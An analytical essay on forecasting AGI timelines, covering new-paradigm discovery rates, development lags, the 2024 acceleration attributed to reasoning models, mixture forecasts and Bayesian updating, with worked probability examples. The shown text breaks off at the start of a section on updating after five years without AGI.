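AI could speed up algorithmic progress a lot without speeding up the discovery of new paradigms much, because it may help more with small changes than with breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in efficiency to many accumulated small changes, and only a minority to breakthroughs like the transformer. If new paradigms are discovered at an average rate of one every 9 years, the chance of at least one within a decade is 67 percent. If AI made the whole search five times as fast, the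 chance would be over 99 percent. If AI sped up the engineering but left people to choose the research directions, and the overall search went only 1.2 times as fast, the chance would be 74 percent. The conference papers that AI agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues showed competent engineering but poor judgment, which suggests that forecasters should take the 74 percent figure seriously.

Help from AI also has to grow faster than the problems get harder. Genewein and colleagues describe these as two competing exponential trends, whose outcome depends on the difference between their rates. Suppose AI raises research output by 40 percent a year, while the effort required for each advance rises by 30 percent a year. After ten years, discoveries come about twice as often. If the two figures are swapped, discoveries come about half as often. Genewein and colleagues point out that this difference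 is hard to measure early on, when forecasters most need it.

### When one discovery is not enough

All these estimates concern the next paradigm, which may not reach the target. If a new paradigm appears every 9 years on average, and each has a one-in-three chance of being good enough, then one that is good enough appears every 27 years on average. The chance of finding one within ten years is 31 percent, compared with 67 percent for finding any new paradigm. Several shifts on Alexander's list improved AI enormously without producing AGI, so a forecaster needs a reason to think the next one will produce it. Critics who think they know what deep learning is missing have such a reason, if they are right.

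AGI may also need more than one discovery. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning and learning from video as separate problems. Solving one might do nothing for the other. At a rate of 1/9 a year, the expected number of discoveries in ten years is 10/9, or about 1.11, and the chance of at least two is:

1 − e^(−1.11) × (1 + 1.11) = 0.31

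This assumes that discoveries come in a single stream and that any two would be enough. If separate groups worked on the two problems at the same time, and each had a 67 percent chance of success, the chance that both would succeed is 0.67 × 0.67, or 45 percent. If AGI needs two advances as large as deep learning, and such advances come once every 16 years on average, the chance of finding both within ten years is 13 percent.

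Davidson tested how his own forecast would change if AGI required researchers to complete several independent parts. He held fixed the chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research. Surprisingly, his estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent with one part to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. When AGI has many parts, success in the first decades is very unlikely, so more of the fixed total probability lies in later years. His calculation also allows for the possibility that researchers had completed all but one part by 2020. Someone who believes that at least two specific parts are still missing can't use this result, because that belief rules out the possibility that only one remains.

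Some forecasters have tried to count the insights that AI still needs. The Median Group, a research group, compiled a list of major insights in the history of AI and built an interactive model from it. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the model's central assumption, that progress comes from "accumulating insights" that let AI do more with the same resources. The user guesses what share of all the insights researchers have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take. Suppose researchers have found 100 insights and add two a year. If that is 80 percent of what AGI needs, 25 remain and the wait is about 12 years. If it is half, the wait is 50 years, and if it is 20 percent, the wait is 200. The historical list helps to estimate the pace, but the result depends mostly on the guess about the share. Davidson designed his method to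 avoid this kind of guess.

Counting also assumes that progress comes in recognisable units. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks whether the rest of the path to AGI will include moments of insight or will be a long grind with no key insights identifiable even afterwards. If it is a grind, many small changes could add up to a new paradigm while a forecaster is still waiting for a single event. The past efficiency gains that Genewein and colleagues describe make this a real possibility, at least for changes within deep learning.

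Forecasting discovery time involves so many choices that Genewein and colleagues' general advice about forecasting AI suits it well. They warn that a median may give decision-makers little information when uncertainty is this large, and they recommend keeping several quantitative models and revising them often. Replacing the models with one compromise figure can badly distort a forecast. For example, if the average wait is equally likely to be 5 years or 50, the chance of a discovery within ten years is 52 percent, but a forecaster who used the midpoint of 27.5 years would get 30 percent.

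## How a new paradigm would change the pace

After someone discovers a new paradigm, developers still have to make it work at scale before it can produce transformative AI. The time this takes is the development lag, and published guesses range from almost nothing to well over seven years. A forecaster also needs to estimate how fast AI would progress after the switch, because a new method may improve faster or more slowly than the one it replaces.

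### From the transformer to ChatGPT

People on every side of this question cite the history of LLMs. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost five and a half years later.

| Date | Step | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | A transformer for translation, with about 200 million weights | Idea |
| June 2018 | GPT-1, first trained to predict text, with 117 million weights | Idea |
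| February 2019 | GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights | Scaling |
| Mid-2020 | GPT-3, with 175 billion weights | Scaling |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT, trained further on human feedback | Idea |
| March 2022 | Hoffmann's group corrects the balance between model size and text | Idea |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Product |

The steps that mainly made models bigger took about two years and increased the number of weights 1,500-fold. Ideas and product work took the other three and a half years. The ideas made a big difference. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

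The division is rough, because some of the ideas depended on scaling. Before Hoffmann's correction, developers made models too large for the amount of text they used. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that this error mattered little until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

ChatGPT is also the wrong endpoint for a forecast of AGI. If LLMs reach AGI, the transformer will have taken more than nine years to get there. If they never do, the transformer's history is evidence of how fast a method becomes useful, but not of how long one takes to reach AGI.

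### A new paradigm that starts where LLMs stop

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that the next wait will be shorter because most of the five years before ChatGPT went into scaling up, which developers have already done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. He also thinks companies won't risk switching to a new paradigm until LLMs stop improving with scale, so he expects the new method to start at about the level where LLMs stopped and to advance at the same rate.

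Existing data centres could let developers scale up a new paradigm faster than they scaled up transformers. The original transformer took about 2 × 10^19 operations to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, mostly during 2022, according to an estimate that Byrnes cites in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). That is a millionfold increase in about five years. A developer who already had the chips could achieve the same increase in six tenfold steps, which would take 18 months if each step took three months to run and check.

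But a new method may not be able to use everything developers have built for LLMs. In the comments on Bouchard's essay, the reader titotal objects that much of today's software and expertise suits only the current kind of AI, so a different method would have bottlenecks of its own. Byrnes answers that general tools do carry over. Docker and Kubernetes, which package software and manage it across many machines, began as cloud computing tools and later helped researchers train neural networks.

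A new paradigm might lose much of the reduction in training costs achieved for LLMs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it for $73. He guesses that the 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), better use of the chips (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Only the hardware saving would certainly carry over to a different paradigm. In the worst case, developers would have to find the other 100-fold saving again, though probably in less than the seven years it took the first time.

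Alexander's argument also requires the new method to start at the level where LLMs stopped. A method that can reuse trained LLMs might start there, but one that can't would start with no knowledge. Suppose LLMs stall at 100 points on some scale, and a new method then starts at 40 and gains 30 a year. The best available AI would stay at 100 for two years before progress resumed.

### Years of obscurity, then a sudden advance

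Byrnes expects a much more abrupt change. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that LLMs lack. As evidence that this core exists, he cites the human cortex, which he describes as a largely uniform learning system. He expects a method that captures this core to remain obscure for a long time, then go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years. That last stage might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that LLMs need to cross the same gap in *AI 2027*.

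His main reason is that LLMs get an early boost from imitating human text, while he thinks a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in board games. He argues that any obstacle capable of stopping such a system short of superintelligence would also stop it from using language or doing valuable intellectual work, so by the time it could do those things, researchers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. He also expects it to need less than a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022, with training runs lasting a couple of weeks, so researchers could test improvements quickly.

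Byrnes points out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though developers had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts. A new paradigm would start with both. This is good evidence that a method can go from obscurity to wide use in less than five years, but much weaker evidence for his two-year limit, since GPT-4 was far from superintelligent.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replies in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that weaker versions of the new method would come first. Developers might combine these with LLMs, or make up for their inefficiency with vast computing power. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research in this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. A method with a simple core can also take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain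 the core of modern LLMs, which took years of research to build.

Greenblatt also disputes the lesson from board games. He estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill with each tenfold increase in computation. Going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, which he estimates took 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top human experts. At that rate, the same gain would take about 40,000 times as much computation.

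Byrnes responds by comparing LLMs to the fairly good Go programs that AlphaGo soon overtook with a different method. Greenblatt notes that this comparison implies LLMs would automate a substantial part of human work first and that their successor would need vast computing resources. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because companies would have strong reasons to use a partial version of a promising method. But nobody knows what the method would be, so forecasters can't rule out the sudden case.

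### At least seven years from concept to AGI

Bouchard considers it extremely unlikely that a new paradigm would go from concept to working AGI within seven years, even if someone found it soon. One reason is that AGI may need as much computation as a human brain. Estimates vary enormously, but a common one is 10^18 operations per second, about what each of the three fastest supercomputers can do. AI companies can build machines on that scale, but most researchers with untested ideas can't use them, so they could wait years for enough computing power to develop a new method.

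Some earlier methods took much longer than seven years. The mathematics for adjusting the inner layers of a neural network dates from 1970, and deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. In a 2024 interview, LeCun said reaching human-level AI through the research plan he published in 2022 would take at least a decade, and probably much more.

Byrnes answers Bouchard by imagining someone in 2018 being told, correctly, that a method known from only a paper or two would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and solve olympiad mathematics problems within seven years. That person would have found this absurd. Bouchard replies that LLMs still weren't AGI after those seven years. Even if people who expect AGI from LLMs in another two to seven years are right, LLMs would have taken 9 to 14 years in total to reach it.

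That reply is correct about LLMs, but it doesn't set a minimum time for their successor, which would start with far more money and computing power than LLMs had in 2018. The two sides also disagree less than it seems. Byrnes agrees that the path from the first obscure paper takes much longer than seven years, and he says he wouldn't have objected to a probability of less than 20 percent. He mainly objects to the near-certainty of "extremely unlikely".

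### The change of pace in 2024

Reasoning models are a small test of whether progress pauses when developers change methods. OpenAI previewed its first one, o1, in September 2024. Two months later, Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Centre for Future Generations reports that leaks pointed to the same trend at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Measured progress then sped up. METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons fell from about 7 months to about 4. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its capabilities index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after. Over the 29 months to September 2026, that difference adds up to about 17 points, or about two years of progress at the old rate.

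The timing of the acceleration doesn't perfectly match the release of o1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the 90 percent acceleration of its index to April 2024, five months before o1. It dates the acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024 and puts it at only 40 percent, which would have cut a 7-month doubling time to 5 months. The 4-month figure comes from later models and a revised set of tasks. Epoch's index values from before 2023 are also very uncertain, which makes the earlier rate of progress uncertain too.

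Alexander was right that one method could take over from another without a long gap, but the rate of progress changed. The shift to reasoning models is also an easier test of his claim than a shift to a new paradigm would be, because reasoning models are still LLMs. Developers built them from models they had already pretrained, so the reasoning models started with everything those models had learned.

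One of several possible explanations for the faster pace is that developers got a one-time gain from devoting more computation to reinforcement learning. At first it used so little of their training computation that they could increase it much faster than the total. Suppose total training computation grows fourfold a year while the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1 to 50 percent over two years. Computation for reinforcement learning then grows about 28-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, so its growth soon falls back to about fourfold a year. If this explanation is right, progress should slow in 2026 or 2027.

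The slope may instead have changed permanently. Epoch AI tested how well several curves, including a hyperbolic one, predicted data left out of the fit. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI later found that the frontier has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because developers now put most of their effort into reasoning models.

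Progress may also have been faster than exponential all along. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, a doubling time of 7 months falls to about 4 by the sixth doubling, less than three years later. A forecaster who fits two straight lines to such a curve will find a break that doesn't exist. Epoch's test counts against this explanation, but it covers only a few years and one change of method.

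The assumed doubling time matters a great deal for the next few years. Five more doublings would take 35 months if the doubling time returned to 7 months immediately, 20 months if it stayed at 4, and about 16 months if each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last.

By November 2026, the slowdown had not appeared, and METR had found the doubled pace at Anthropic. According to Globaia, a science-communication group, METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index and included unreleased models. The explanations are now harder to tell apart, because AI's help with research could hide a shrinking gain from reinforcement learning.

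### How much progress came from a few large changes

Many forecasts assume that better algorithms make training more efficient at a steady rate. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later investigated which changes were responsible.

Experiments on a small transformer varied one component at a time and measured how much computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains from changes since the LSTM, an older network design, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but together the changes improved efficiency only 7.9-fold because their benefits overlap.

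The transformer itself was different, because its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the amount of computation developers used in 2017, the advantage was about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 and estimated a total improvement of about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total on a logarithmic scale |
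|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

A single invention whose advantage grows with scale can look like a steady stream of inventions. Suppose a method's advantage over its predecessor doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. If a developer switches to it and then increases computation 10,000-fold without changing anything else, the developer's algorithms will appear to have become 16 times as efficient since the switch, compared with the old method. Whether a trend appears can also depend on which method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that transformers that use only part of their network for each token gain about 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to ordinary transformers.

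If algorithmic gains depend on scale, forecasts are more sensitive to a slowdown in the growth of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues use growth rates of 4.1-fold a year for computation and about 2.1-fold for algorithms. At these rates, effective compute grows a thousandfold in 3.2 years. If growth in computation halves on a logarithmic scale while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the same increase takes 4.8 years. If all the algorithmic gains depend on scale and slow in proportion, it takes 6.4 years.

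Gundlach and colleagues conclude that rare changes of architecture interrupted long periods of small refinements, and that keeping up the past trend may depend on finding more new architectures. Another invention like the transformer could be hard to recognise, because its advantage may be small in experiments that use little compute. This counts against Alexander's view that companies would need only a few months to test alternatives, although they can run much larger tests than university researchers can.

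In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer and well-chosen settings for it. He takes this as evidence that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency a method allows, which would make progress after a paradigm shift sudden. He doesn't consider the analogy between LLMs and a new paradigm strong evidence, and he says he isn't an expert on training LLMs.

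Better data may also account for much of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compare improvements in models between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 with improvements in training text over roughly the same period. Developers went from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit to far larger collections filtered with trained classifiers. On a naive reading, which Patel and Han qualify, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. A new method that learns from text could use these collections immediately, but developers would have to repeat much of this work for one that learns from video or robot movements.

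All these estimates are uncertain. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million weights, so they had to extrapolate very far to get their figures for 2023. They also left out reinforcement learning and did no experiments on data. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some assumptions could shift such estimates by almost a factor of ten.

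### Setting a development lag

A forecaster can base the development lag on how much of the existing work a new method could reuse. The ranges below are judgments, since no paradigm has yet reached AGI:

| Level replaced | What developers could probably keep | Plausible lag |
|---|---|---|
| Current training recipe | Trained models, data, software and chips | A few months to 2 years |
| LLMs | Chips, much of the software and some of the data | 2 to 10 years |
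| Deep learning | General-purpose computers and some software | Under 2 years to more than 20 |

The first range is based on the ten months between the preview of o1 and the gold medals in mathematics. Between the transformer and ChatGPT, ideas and product work took three and a half years. The second range starts lower than that because more researchers would now be working on the problem, and it extends to 10 years because nine years of work on LLMs have not produced AGI. The third range is wide because Byrnes and Bouchard could each be right about a method that nobody has seen.

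The forecaster also has to decide when the lag begins. Suppose someone publishes the right idea in 2028, nobody takes it seriously until 2040, and it produces AGI in 2041. The lag is 13 years from publication but only one year from when people take the idea seriously. Either starting point works if the estimate of discovery time ends at the same point. A forecast that ends discovery time in 2040 and then adds the 13-year lag counts the 12 years of obscurity twice and puts AGI in 2053.

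## Combining the possibilities in one forecast

Once a forecaster has estimated the probability that current methods suffice and how long AGI would take in either case, she can combine her estimates in one formula. For any number of years *t* from now:

P(AGI within *t* years) = *p* × F₁(*t*) + (1 − *p*) × F₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the sufficiency probability, F₁(*t*) is the chance of AGI within *t* years if current methods suffice, and F₂(*t*) is the chance if they don't. In the second case, the time to AGI is the discovery time plus the development lag. The combined forecast is called a mixture forecast.

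### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the forecaster sets *p* at 60 percent, near the middle of the 42 to 77 percent range derived above from survey answers and later benchmark results. Assuming current methods suffice, she gives AGI a 45 percent chance of arriving within 5 years, 75 percent within 10 and 95 percent within 20.

If current methods fall short, she estimates discovery time with Lindy's law and the transformer's age of nine years, as Astral Codex Ten does. The chance that the search lasts more than *s* years is then 9 ÷ (9 + *s*). She also allows four years to develop the new method, so AGI within *t* years requires a discovery within *t* − 4 years. For any *t* above 4:

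F₂(*t*) = 1 − 9 ÷ (9 + *t* − 4) = (*t* − 4) ÷ (*t* + 5)

This gives 10 percent at 5 years, 40 percent at 10 and 64 percent at 20. Her combined forecast for ten years is:

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.61

The table repeats the calculation for other dates and assumptions. The last two columns also assume that F₁ rises in a straight line between her three dates and reaches 100 percent in year 30.

| *p* | Median discovery time | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
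|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Not needed | 45% | 75% | 95% | Year 6 | Year 18 |
| 60% | 9 years | 31% | 61% | 83% | Year 8 | Year 31 |
| 60% | 16 years | 29% | 56% | 77% | Year 9 | Year 52 |
| 20% | 9 years | 17% | 47% | 70% | Year 11 | Year 67 |
| 0% | 9 years | 10% | 40% | 64% | Year 13 | Year 85 |

Allowing a 40 percent chance that current methods fall short moves the median from year 6 to year 8, but the 90 percent date from year 18 to year 31. Using deep learning's age of 16 years instead of the transformer's adds only one more year to the median, but 21 more years to the 90 percent date.

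The late tail moves more because it consists almost entirely of futures in which current methods failed. In the 60 percent example, there is a 17 percent chance of no AGI after 20 years. Failed methods account for 14 of those 17 points, and slow progress with methods that do suffice accounts for the other 3. By year 30, only the failures are left, and the chance of still waiting is (1 − *p*) × 9 ÷ (*t* + 5). Setting this equal to 10 percent gives the 90 percent date:

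*t* = 90 × (1 − *p*) − 5

Each 10-point cut in *p* therefore delays that date by nine years but delays the median by less than one year. The combined forecast rises by nearly 6 points a year around year 8 but by only 0.3 points a year around year 31, so a small loss of probability takes far longer to make up at the later date.

F₁ can itself have a long tail. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters told a reader that evidence for a later date might make the group less confident, because it would spread the uncertainty over more years. One reason is that the model projects that computing power and human labour will grow more slowly in later years.

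The formula averages probabilities. The two cases reach 90 percent in years 18 and 85, and averaging those dates instead, with the same weights, would give year 45, which is 14 years too late. Averaging over possible lags matters much less here. If the lag is equally likely to be two years or six, F₂ is 12.5 percent at five years instead of 10, and 39 percent at ten years instead of 40.

A forecaster can add other cases, such as a slowdown, in the same way. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given dates that assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, and that this delays AGI by five years. With the delay, the chance of AGI within ten years equals the original chance within five, which is 31 percent. The overall chance within ten years falls from 61 percent to 0.7 × 0.61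 + 0.3 × 0.31, or 52 percent.

### A yearly chance that the trend changes

The mixture formula treats whether current methods fail as a single yes-or-no question. In December 2025, Kokotajlo considered an alternative in which new paradigms have some chance each year of changing the slope of the trend.

His forecast was already very sensitive to the slope. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), replacing his superexponential curve with an exponential one moved the date for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034, and then using the faster doubling time of about four months, seen since developers began relying on reinforcement learning, brought it back to 2030. The AI Futures Project reported that by April 2026 he and Lifland had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. For a target eight doublings away, a cut from 5.5 to 4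 brings the date forward by a year. They revised their estimates after seeing new data, whereas a slope-change model would allow for such surprises in advance.

A combined forecast needs an estimate of how often trends change. The AI Futures Project suggests as a rule of thumb, based on Lindy's law, that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. METR's time-horizon trend covers about seven years, so by that rule it has a 58 percent chance (7 ÷ 12) of lasting five more. Assuming a 10 percent chance of a change each year gives almost the same answer, 59 percent (0.9^5).

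In a simple simulation, suppose that AGI is six years away at the current pace. At the end of each year of progress before AGI arrives, there is a 10 percent chance that the current method stops improving. During a stall, there is a 10 percent chance each year that a replacement becomes ready, after which progress resumes at the old pace and can stall again. In one possible run, AI progresses for three years, stalls for eight, and progresses for three more, so AGI arrives in year 14. The model is simple enough to work out the exact probabilities over all possible runs:

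| Result | Slope-change model | Mixture with *p* = 60% and a 9-year median search |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 10 years | 71% | 61% |
| AGI within 20 years | 88% | 83% |
| 90% chance by | Year 23 | Year 31 |
| No AGI after 50 years | Just under 1% | 6.5% |

The two models give current methods almost the same chance of success, because 59 percent of runs never stall. But their tails are very different. In the simulation, a replacement always has a 10 percent chance of becoming ready in the next year, so very long stalls are rare. Lindy's law allows for the true rate being much lower. A forecaster who prefers the simulation can restore the long tail by drawing a rate at random for each run.

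She also has to decide which way the slope might change. If only one change could happen, and it doubled the pace instead of stopping progress, there would be a 41 percent chance of AGI between three and a half and five and a half years from now, and AGI would never take longer than six years. Past changes can't settle which direction to expect, because the bends in the trend around 2010 and 2024 were both accelerations. A model based only on those would leave out the stall that critics expect.

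A forecast can change smoothly even when the simulated runs behind it change suddenly. Kokotajlo points out in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that a forecaster who expects an abrupt shift should still be uncertain about when it will happen. The probability that it has happened by a given date therefore rises fairly smoothly.

A slope-change model can account for how far AI had come when progress stopped, and it allows for more than one stall. This helps a forecaster who expects methods to overlap or follow one another quickly. The mixture formula needs fewer guesses, and a critic who disagrees only about *p* can change that number without rebuilding the rest of the forecast.

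### Widening by judgement

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have so far adjusted their model's output by judgement instead of using either approach. Lifland's December 2025 adjustments delayed his model's median date for the automated coder by about a year and a half, from late 2030 to mid-2032, but delayed its 90 percent date by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085. The mixture formula also delays the 90 percent date much more than the median.

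Part of his reason was that the group's earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, while his own median was 2030, which he later thought looked more accurate. He applied a smaller correction for unknown mistakes this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

His doubts about the model moved some of his dates later and others earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he expected the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's forecast, but AI that matches top experts a year and a half earlier. The model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, which he expected to speed up the later stages.

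Kokotajlo's adjustment is less clear, because the published versions of the December post differ. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he moves his median for the automated coder from 2029 to 2030. In the version on the AI Futures Project's site, he keeps the model's median and only widens the range. The group's April update gave his earlier median as late 2029, which fits the second version better. In both versions, he makes very early and very late dates more likely and gives a 9 percent chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026.

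Halstead made a simpler correction in August 2026. His model gave the automated coder a 70 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. This felt too confident to him, so he cut the figures to 60 and 80 percent. A mixture can produce the same cuts. Suppose he trusted the model with probability 5/6 and otherwise gave the automated coder a 10 percent chance by 2030 and 30 percent by 2035:

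5/6 × 0.70 + 1/6 × 0.10 = 0.60

5/6 × 0.90 + 1/6 × 0.30 = 0.80

Other numbers would fit equally well, and Halstead didn't say he reasoned this way. But writing out the adjustment lets people argue about it. Someone who trusts the model less can change the 5/6, and someone who expects new methods to replace current ones quickly can raise the 10 and 30 percent.

The forecasters can use judgement to account for considerations that nobody knows how to model, and they are open about their adjustments. But one adjustment may have several reasons behind it. Lifland added 23 years to cover both unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. If data turned out to be plentiful, an outsider couldn't tell how many of those years to remove.

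### Mistakes in combining the cases

A forecaster can estimate each part of a mixture sensibly and still combine them badly.

One mistake is to count past shifts twice. Suppose an index of AI capabilities rose 100 points in ten years, 60 from steady refinement and 20 from each of two shifts in method. Extending the trend at 10 points a year already assumes that such shifts will continue. A forecaster who then adds 20 points for a new shift every five years projects 14 points a year. She can catch the mistake by applying her method to the same ten years, where it gives a rise of 140 points instead of 100. A sceptic makes the same mistake in reverse by adding a delay for every ordinary new idea, although the trend already includes the time researchers spent finding such ideas.

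It is also wrong to treat a new paradigm only as a source of delay. The basic formula does this if F₁ includes only AGI built with current methods, because a better method could arrive first even if current ones would eventually have worked. If the two routes are independent, the chance of AGI in the case where current methods suffice becomes:

1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂)

In the 60 percent example, this raises the combined forecast from 31, 61 and 83 percent to 34, 67 and 85 percent. To check for the mistake, the forecaster can imagine that someone announces a working replacement for LLMs tomorrow. Her expected date for transformative AI should move earlier, even if she was already certain that LLMs would eventually produce it.

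Assuming the two routes are independent can also be a mistake. *beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a personal statement on LessWrong, says that transformers won't reach TAI but will speed up the search for their successor. It gives a timeline of 2 to 10 years, weighted toward the early years. A forecaster who agrees should expect the successor to be found sooner if LLMs automate much of AI research before stalling than if they stall next year.

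Suppose that in half of the futures where current methods fall short, they still make the search three times as fast. The 9 in Lindy's law becomes 3 in those futures. Averaging over both halves raises F₂ from 10, 40 and 64 percent to about 18, 53 and 74 percent. With *p* at 60 percent, the combined forecast becomes 34, 66 and 87 percent.

Dependence can also make the forecast later. If LLMs fail despite enormous investment, AGI may be harder than most researchers thought, and investors may be less willing to fund the next attempt. F₂ is the chance of AGI in a world where current methods have failed, so the forecaster has to imagine that world rather than today's field with the LLMs removed. If F₂ stays the same whatever she assumes about why the methods failed, she probably hasn't done this.

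Finally, a forecaster may lengthen the tail of her forecast without a reason. Suppose she moves her 90 percent date from year 31 to year 60 because year 31 sounds too early. In the mixture, she can justify this by cutting *p* to 28 percent or by raising the median discovery time from 9 years to about 19. But these changes also lower her probability of AGI within ten years from 61 percent to 50 or 55 percent. If she keeps the ten-year figure, she needs another explanation for the extra years, such as a small chance that AGI needs several discoveries in a row.

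### When the model itself is wrong

Avoiding all these mistakes still leaves the possibility that the whole calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for catastrophic risks such as accidents in particle physics experiments. They pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound:

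P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

This has the same form as the mixture formula. In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

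The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. Suppose a model gives AGI a 99 percent chance by some date, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case she would give 50 percent. Her overall probability is 94 percent, so the chance of no AGI by that date has risen from 1 percent to 6 percent. If the model gave 60 percent, the same doubt would lower the result by only one point.

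Ord and colleagues argue that an argument can fail in three ways. The theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculations. To show how often calculations go wrong, they cite an analysis of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in about 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

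AI forecasts have had similar problems. The AI Futures Project says its original *AI 2027* model assumed, without the forecasters realising, that software would not become harder to improve. The model also contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the near term. With median settings, one version of the model predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027. The rebuilt model predicted one in December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from reducing the estimated effect of early automation. The rest came from slower growth in computing power and staff, limits on computing power for experiments, and new parameter estimates.

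A forecaster who has already used *p* to allow for doubt about whether current methods suffice, which is a doubt about theory, shouldn't deduct it again, but she still has to allow for other failures. Suppose she gives the rest of the theory a 90 percent chance of being adequate, the model an 80 percent chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations a 95 percent chance. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 68 percent. If she would give AGI a 35 percent chance within ten years without the argument, her forecast falls from 61 percent to 53 percent.

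She could just as reasonably have chosen a number above 61 percent, because knowing that a model is wrong doesn't mean knowing in which direction. The *AI 2027* model may be an example. The rebuilt model's date for a superhuman coder was almost five years later than the original's, but in August 2026 the AI Futures Project calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 percent of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. If a superhuman coder followed soon afterwards, the faulty model's date would be closer than the corrected one.

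A separate argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that the conclusion is based on a flaw, but only if the two arguments can fail independently. In August 2026, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. If each method had a 20 percent chance of being badly wrong and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were badly wrong would be less than 1 percent. But the methods share some assumptions, including the projection of effective compute. If those assumptions had a 15 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three methods would fail together would be about 15 percent.

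## Revising the forecast as evidence arrives

The sufficiency probability *p* should change as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that current methods suffice divided by the probability that they don't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if current methods suffice ÷ chance of the evidence if they don't)

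### Five years without AGI

In the mixture example, the forecaster set *p* at 60 percent, which gives odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. She gave AGI a 45 percent chance of arriving within five years if current methods suffice and a 10 percent chance if they don't. Five years without AGI therefore had a 55 percent chance if they suffice and a 90 percent chance if they don't:

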